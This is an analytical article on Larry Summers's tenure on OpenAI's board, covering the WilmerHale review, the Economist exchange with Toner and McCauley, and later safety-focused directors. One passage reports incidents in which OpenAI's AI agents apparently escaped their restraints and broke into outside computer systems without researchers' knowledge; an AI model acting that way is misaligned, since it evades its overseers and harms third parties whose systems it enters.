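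This is a fair account of who had left. Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and Toner worked on AI policy, so the board lost most of its specialist knowledge in one night. But it is doubtful as an explanation of why they had dismissed Altman. Toner wrote that the decision was about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company" and that she and her colleagues had not been trying to slow OpenAI down. D'Angelo is also hard to place in either of Roose's two teams, since he voted with the supposed losers but kept his seat.

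### Did the board need a safety specialist?

One possible defence of the initial board is that directors need general judgement as well as specialist knowledge. The board's most urgent jobs were to calm the company, recruit more directors and commission the investigation, and none of these required an understanding of machine learning. Summers had run a government department and a university, so he had more relevant experience for that work than most AI researchers.

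But this argument supports a mix of generalists and specialists, and the initial board had no safety specialist. It also held full authority over OpenAI while it looked for new members. General judgement is of limited use to directors who cannot tell whether an executive's technical assurances are true. The old board had reportedly run into this difficulty over the safety approvals for GPT-4. The defence became weaker in March 2024, when OpenAI, after more than three months and with the help of a search firm, chose three more people with backgrounds in management, medicine and law.

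Another defence relies on a favourable comment that Summers made about effective altruism in 2017. The comment might have reassured people who feared that the new directors would be hostile to a movement Toner and McCauley had ties to, but it is little evidence that he knew about AI safety. Effective altruists also work on global poverty and health, and Summers, a former chief economist of the World Bank, could easily have admired that work without having thought about how to control advanced AI systems.

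Nadella testified in 2026 that safety had not been the problem. Toner's account partly supports him. She told the Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that the dismissal had been about a lack of trust, not AI safety, according to a summary in Fortune (2023).

But the reason for a chief executive's dismissal does not determine what the board needs to know. A bank that fires its chief executive for lying still needs directors who understand lending. At OpenAI, trust and safety were also hard to separate, because safety was one of the things the directors wanted to be able to trust Altman about. Nadella also had an interest in the answer, since Microsoft was a defendant in the case and OpenAI's largest investor. Roose had pointed out in 2023 that more conventional governance suited Microsoft well.

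### Safety researchers join the board

For about eight and a half months after the crisis, OpenAI had no director with a background in AI safety research. During that period, in late May 2024, the company announced that it had begun training its latest frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) and had formed a Safety and Security Committee. Many of the committee's members were sitting directors, according to VentureBeat.

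These directors could ask OpenAI's own researchers for advice, but the researchers worked for the executives the board was supposed to check. Former employees had a strong reason to keep quiet. In a letter to Altman that year, the Democratic lawmakers Elizabeth Warren and Lori Trahan complained that OpenAI had routinely put non-disparagement clauses in its contracts. Under these clauses, former employees who criticised the company stood to lose all the equity they had earned.

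Zico Kolter joined the board in August 2024. He directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and works mainly on AI safety, including ways to automate safety testing of language models. He also co-founded Gray Swan AI, an AI safety and security company, so he has a business interest in the field as well as academic expertise. According to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, he became chair of the Safety and Security Committee, which has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model.

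Formally, this is the veto that Roose thought no cautious director would get, but it is harder to tell how the committee uses it. *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (Ammon News, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI was facing questions about a series of incidents in which its AI agents had escaped their restraints and broken into outside computer systems without its researchers' knowledge. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about what he thought of its approach to safety.

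When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. Such a corporation must consider its mission and the interests of others as well as those of its shareholders. The Foundation appoints the Group's directors and can replace them at any time. Most Foundation directors sit on both boards, but Kolter sits only on the Foundation board and attends Group board meetings as a non-voting observer. OpenAI committed to putting a second director in the same position within a year.

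Paul Christiano's appointment on 9 September 2026 appears to meet that commitment, about seven weeks before the deadline. From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human interests. He also helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback there, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and advised the US government on testing advanced models. The OpenAI Foundation said he would join Kolter's committee, and praised him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards were adequate.

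Christiano is much more alarmed about AI than Summers appeared to be in his public remarks. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He stressed that these were subjective beliefs and not the output of a model. His main worry is that AI systems will soon do AI research themselves and improve so fast that nobody can control them. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he asked the public to judge the company by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

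Christiano's arrival on OpenAI's board means the US government loses some of his expertise. He remains a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests advanced models, but in that job he will stay out of all model evaluations and all matters involving OpenAI.

The company has also been adding financial experience. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced the appointment of David Vélez, founder of the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the American bank BNY. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, saw the appointments as the clearest sign yet that the company was preparing to go public, possibly in 2027.

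Both bankers vote on the Foundation and Group boards, while Kolter and Christiano vote only on the Foundation's. This may matter less than it seems, because the Foundation controls the Group, and directors who serve only the nonprofit are freer to put its mission ahead of shareholders' returns. Two of the Foundation's eleven directors are safety researchers, and three run banks or investment firms.

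## What did people expect Summers to do, and what did he do?

Hauser mostly criticized Summers's past, but in the Revolving Door Project's press release he also said the appointment should add to fears that AI would be bad "for all but the richest and most opportunistic amongst us". He doubted that Summers would protect workers from bosses who wanted to undercut them with cheaper AI. Other critics expected Summers to resist regulation, as he had with derivatives. Fortune presented the new directors as a win for Altman, who had "secured a more favorable board".

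Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, disagreed. Just after the deal, he wrote that Altman "did not get an obviously controlled board". D'Angelo had already voted to dismiss Altman once, and Summers had a reputation for accepting unpopular conclusions. Mowshowitz expected sensible outsiders to back Altman if he had done nothing wrong. If Altman had acted against OpenAI's charter, Mowshowitz thought directors with more experience and standing than the old board might be able to restrain him.

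A LessWrong commenter also thought Summers's votes would be hard to predict, and saw this as the reason both sides could accept him. The commenter hoped Summers's contacts would help OpenAI lobby for the safety regulation it said it wanted. Bloomberg expected him to recruit directors and sort out the company's governance. An unnamed person familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that the larger board might include Altman and Microsoft.

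Board meetings are private, so outsiders can test these predictions only against what Summers said in public and what the board announced.

### First comments as a director

Summers first spoke about the job on 1 December 2023 on Bloomberg Television, which already paid him as a contributor. According to Bloomberg's *Larry Summers Says OpenAI Technology ‘Extraordinarily Important’* (2023), he said OpenAI had to be a "corporation with a conscience" and be ready to cooperate with government officials on regulation, national security and the development of technology.

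This was friendlier to government than his critics had predicted, but it committed him to very little, since a company can cooperate with officials and still lobby them for weak rules. "Corporation with a conscience" was an odd description of OpenAI, where the nonprofit was supposed to control the corporation. When the interviewer asked whether he had a plan for governing the company safely, Summers answered, "I've been on the job two days." His introductory documents were due that weekend.

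He also stood by his prediction that AI would replace some white-collar workers, but that didn't answer Hauser's question about what Summers would do for those workers.

### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers made up the committee in charge of the independent review that Altman had accepted in November. D'Angelo was not on it, which made sense because he had voted for the dismissal under review. OpenAI announced on 8 December that Taylor and Summers had interviewed several law firms and chosen Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale.

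Brad Smith had worried that Summers would decide Altman's future, and Summers and Taylor now formally had that power. But both had joined the board under the agreement that reinstated Altman, and finding him unfit would have reopened the crisis they had just helped settle.

The lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. On 8 March 2024 OpenAI published the committee's summary of their findings. The lawyers concluded that Altman was dismissed because trust between him and the old board had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the speed of OpenAI's work, its finances or its statements to investors, customers and partners. They found that the old directors had acted within their broad discretion and had not expected to destabilise the company. But the directors had rushed, had given key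 stakeholders no notice, and had neither held a full inquiry nor let Altman respond to their concerns. The lawyers also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

Summers and Taylor recommended that the board endorse the decision to rehire Altman and Brockman. Taylor said the directors had agreed unanimously that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders.

The lawyers judged the old board less harshly than many of Altman's supporters had. Taylor told reporters that the review had concluded the directors "acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). The lawyers also found that the public statement of 17 November, which accused Altman of not being "consistently candid", had accurately described the directors' reasons. But readers of the summary cannot tell whether Altman had actually misled the directors.

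The word "mandate" leaves open whether Altman lied to the board. Directors may decide to keep a chief executive who has lied to them if they think firing him would do more damage, and OpenAI had nearly lost most of its staff when Altman was dismissed.

The full report might settle the question, but OpenAI did not release it. The company had legal reasons to be careful, since Musk was suing it and the Securities and Exchange Commission was examining whether it had misled investors. Still, Summers shares responsibility for the decision. In *An OA update* (2024), the pseudonymous writer Gwern called him and Taylor neutral arbitrators and pointed out that they could put anything they wanted in the report because they were two of the three directors. By the same reasoning, they could have voted to publish it.

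Some observers doubted that the review had been serious. Mowshowitz (2024) headed one part of his analysis "The Investigation Probably Was Not Real". He relied on a Washington Post article in which a person whom WilmerHale had interviewed said the firm offered no way to share information confidentially. If so, employees would have had to put their names to complaints about Altman while he was still running the company. Gwern had heard the same thing, and also that the lawyers were looking only at the dismissal. He thought that question was too narrow to produce grounds for removing Altman.

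The complaint about confidentiality is serious, but the public evidence for it comes from unnamed people. The claim about scope is harder to accept because, according to the summary, the lawyers also examined management and governance problems that they had identified themselves. Mowshowitz conceded that the investigation was "only mostly fake", because nobody could be sure what the lawyers would find.

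The board seems to have recognised that staff needed a safer way to complain. Along with the findings, it announced a hotline for employees and contractors to report problems anonymously.

### Altman's return to the board

In November, Altman had given up his demand for a board seat to get his job back. The board gave him one on the day it published the findings. He told reporters he was pleased "this whole thing is over" and apologised for how he had handled a dispute with a former director.

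Chief executives commonly sit on their companies' boards, and Altman now had only one vote of seven. But the old board had fallen out with him over whether it could supervise him, and the new one gave him back his seat without publishing the evidence that he could be trusted.

Mowshowitz now thought Altman was "firmly back in control". He was less concerned about Altman's vote than about the three directors who joined with him, none of whom, as far as he could tell, had a technical understanding of AI. He thought only D'Angelo came close to being able to check Altman's technical claims or risk assessments. He expected the directors to let Altman do as he liked unless a problem came to their attention. But none of the newcomers had known strong ties to Altman, so Mowshowitz did not assume they would take Altman's side in another crisis. He still thought the board was independent, as he had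 in November, but he was much less confident that it would use that independence.

Gwern was more pessimistic. He predicted that Altman would gradually replace uncommitted outsiders with loyalists until he had a secure majority. The appointments during Summers's time on the board don't fit this prediction well. The board added Kolter, the safety researcher, Ogunlesi, the financier, and Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency. But a director can become loyal after joining, and outsiders would have no easy way of knowing.

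Bloomberg's forecast was the most accurate. Within four months the initial board had recruited three outside directors and returned Altman to the board, though Microsoft got only its observer's seat. The directors adopted new governance guidelines, strengthened the conflict-of-interest policy and created more committees, including one on OpenAI's mission and strategy. OpenAI announced these changes without explaining what the new rules required, so it is hard to judge how much they constrained anyone.

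### The exchange in The Economist

On 26 May 2024 Toner and McCauley published an essay in The Economist arguing that AI companies must not govern themselves. They reasoned that OpenAI had been the best candidate to govern itself while building advanced AI safely, because its directors had a duty to its mission and the power to enforce it. Their experience at OpenAI had convinced them that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" (quoted in Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). They concluded that governments had to regulate the industry.

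They also stood by their decision to dismiss Altman. Kachwala (2024) reports in *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* that they cited his return to the board and the loss of senior safety staff as bad signs for OpenAI. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the superalignment team, had just left. The team studied the long-term risks of AI, including the chance that a system could escape human control. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI disbanded the team.

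In a podcast interview released two days after the essay, Toner accused Altman of years of withholding information, misrepresentation and sometimes "outright lying". She said, for example, that the board had learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had launched. She also said that Altman had lied to other directors to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that rated rival AI company Anthropic's approach to safety above OpenAI's.

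The argument about self-governance relies heavily on one case, and commercial pressure is not the only explanation for what happened. WilmerHale's lawyers had faulted the old board for moving too fast and without warning, and a better prepared board might have kept more of the staff on its side. But preparation would not have changed OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft's money and on employees who could leave together. Toner and McCauley were writing about that dependence, which other AI companies share.

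Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist on 30 May. Their reply is the fullest public statement of Summers's view of safety at OpenAI, although he shared the byline with the board's chair. They rejected the two women's account of the crisis and said that both had given ample input to the WilmerHale review. The lawyers had found that Altman's dismissal did not arise from concerns about safety or the pace of development. In six months of almost daily contact with the company, Taylor and Summers had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" and consistently collegial with his managers. They added that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months.

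They also argued that OpenAI was dealing with the risks. According to Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024), they cited the new Safety and Security Committee and voluntary commitments OpenAI had made to the White House. They agreed with Toner and McCauley that AI needed effective regulation, and said Altman had "implored" lawmakers to provide it.

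The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of OpenAI, thought Taylor and Summers had answered the wrong charge. He argued in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that the old board had accused Altman of a lack of candour and had never claimed that an immediate danger forced it to act. WilmerHale had blamed a loss of trust, which was consistent with Toner's account, but Taylor and Summers did not mention that finding. They wrote about trust in OpenAI's software rather than the directors' trust in Altman. Marcus said their reply had made him lose confidence in the new board.

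He was right about the omission, and it matters for safety. One of Toner's examples was that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes. If that is true, the directors could not have known how well those processes worked, whether or not any product was dangerous at the time. Taylor and Summers had some excuse for focusing on safety, since readers of an essay about the risks of AI could easily assume that danger was the reason for the dismissal. Kachwala's report for Reuters described the former directors' allegation in a similar way. But Summers had overseen the review and knew what it had found.

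Their point about ChatGPT was a partial answer, because it helps explain why Altman might have thought the launch too minor to report. OpenAI's staff did not foresee how popular ChatGPT would become. Marcus objected that the earlier version was a tool for programmers, not a chatbot for the public, and that the board should have known ChatGPT was coming.

Summers and Taylor's experience of Altman carries some weight because they dealt with the company far more than any outside critic did, but it is weak evidence that he was forthcoming with his directors. If a chief executive withholds information from directors, they may well think him forthcoming until they learn what he left out. Altman's own knowledge also limited what the directors could learn from him. When Vox exposed the non-disparagement clauses that same month, he said he had not known about the threat to former employees' equity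 and should have. If that was true, he could not have told the directors about it, however open he was. The new hotline would not obviously have helped either, since OpenAI had set it up for current employees and contractors.

The evidence about safety measures was weak too. OpenAI had announced the Safety and Security Committee only two days before the reply, after angering employees by dismantling its earlier safety team, as Morris (2024) reported in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*. The committee had no track record yet, and OpenAI's own directors led it. The White House commitments were voluntary. Taylor and Summers were responding to the argument that self-governance fails under pressure, but the measures they listed were also forms of self-governance.

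### Regulation and the 2025 restructuring

The reply in The Economist counts against the prediction that Summers would oppose regulation outright, but he and Taylor supported regulation only in general terms. Neither Kachwala nor Business Insider mentions a particular law that they backed. Altman favoured an international agency to regulate AI, but had also said he was "super nervous about regulatory overreach". The LessWrong commenter had hoped for more than general support, since Summers's value as a lobbyist would have come from persuading officials to adopt specific rules.

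The restructuring of October 2025 was the most important change to OpenAI while Summers was a director. Musk asked the court to undo it in the lawsuit that went to trial the following spring, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. Summers shares responsibility for the restructuring as a director, but his own part is unclear. He may have pressed for the nonprofit to keep control of the business, or for better terms for investors, or done little. Metz described his two years on the board but credited him with only one specific piece of work, the review of Altman's dismissal.

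That leaves Hauser's broadest prediction largely untested. OpenAI became a more conventional business in those two years, as he might have expected, but the pressure to do so came from investors and the cost of building AI. It would have existed even if another economist had held Summers's seat. There is also no documented case of Summers helping or hurting workers through his vote.

It is similarly hard to tell whether Summers restrained Altman. Both times he publicly took a position on Altman's conduct, in March and May 2024, Summers supported him. He may have been tougher in private, as good directors often are. But showing that he was a check on Altman would require an example of a decision he changed, and his public statements don't include one.

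### The Epstein emails and his resignation

Summers left the board over his emails with Jeffrey Epstein, which were unrelated to his work at OpenAI. The House Oversight Committee released the emails in November 2025, along with other documents from Epstein's estate. On 17 November, Summers said he was "deeply ashamed" and took full responsibility for his "misguided decision to continue communicating" with Epstein. He said he would step back from public commitments but keep teaching at Harvard.

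He resigned from OpenAI's board two days later, saying the decision was in line with Monday's announcement. He said he was grateful for the chance to serve and excited about the company's potential. The board replied that it respected his decision and appreciated "his many contributions and the perspective he brought". He also gave up or lost other positions, including his paid role at Bloomberg Television and the chair of the Center for Global Development, a research institute.

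Senator Elizabeth Warren called on Harvard to cut ties with Summers, and the university opened a new investigation into his links with Epstein, according to *Larry Summers resigns from OpenAI board in wake of Epstein email revelations* (Hutchinson, 2025). Hutchinson also reported that no Epstein survivor had accused Summers of wrongdoing and that no public evidence suggested he took part in Epstein's crimes.

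Neither Metz nor Hutchinson quotes anyone criticising how OpenAI vetted Summers, but it is fair to question the vetting. The old board and Altman's camp had settled on him in a hurry. His flights on Epstein's plane were already public, which was reason enough to ask about the relationship. The emails were not yet public, so the directors would have had to rely on him for a full answer. In its statement, OpenAI did not say whether anyone had asked him, or whether the other directors had wanted him to leave.
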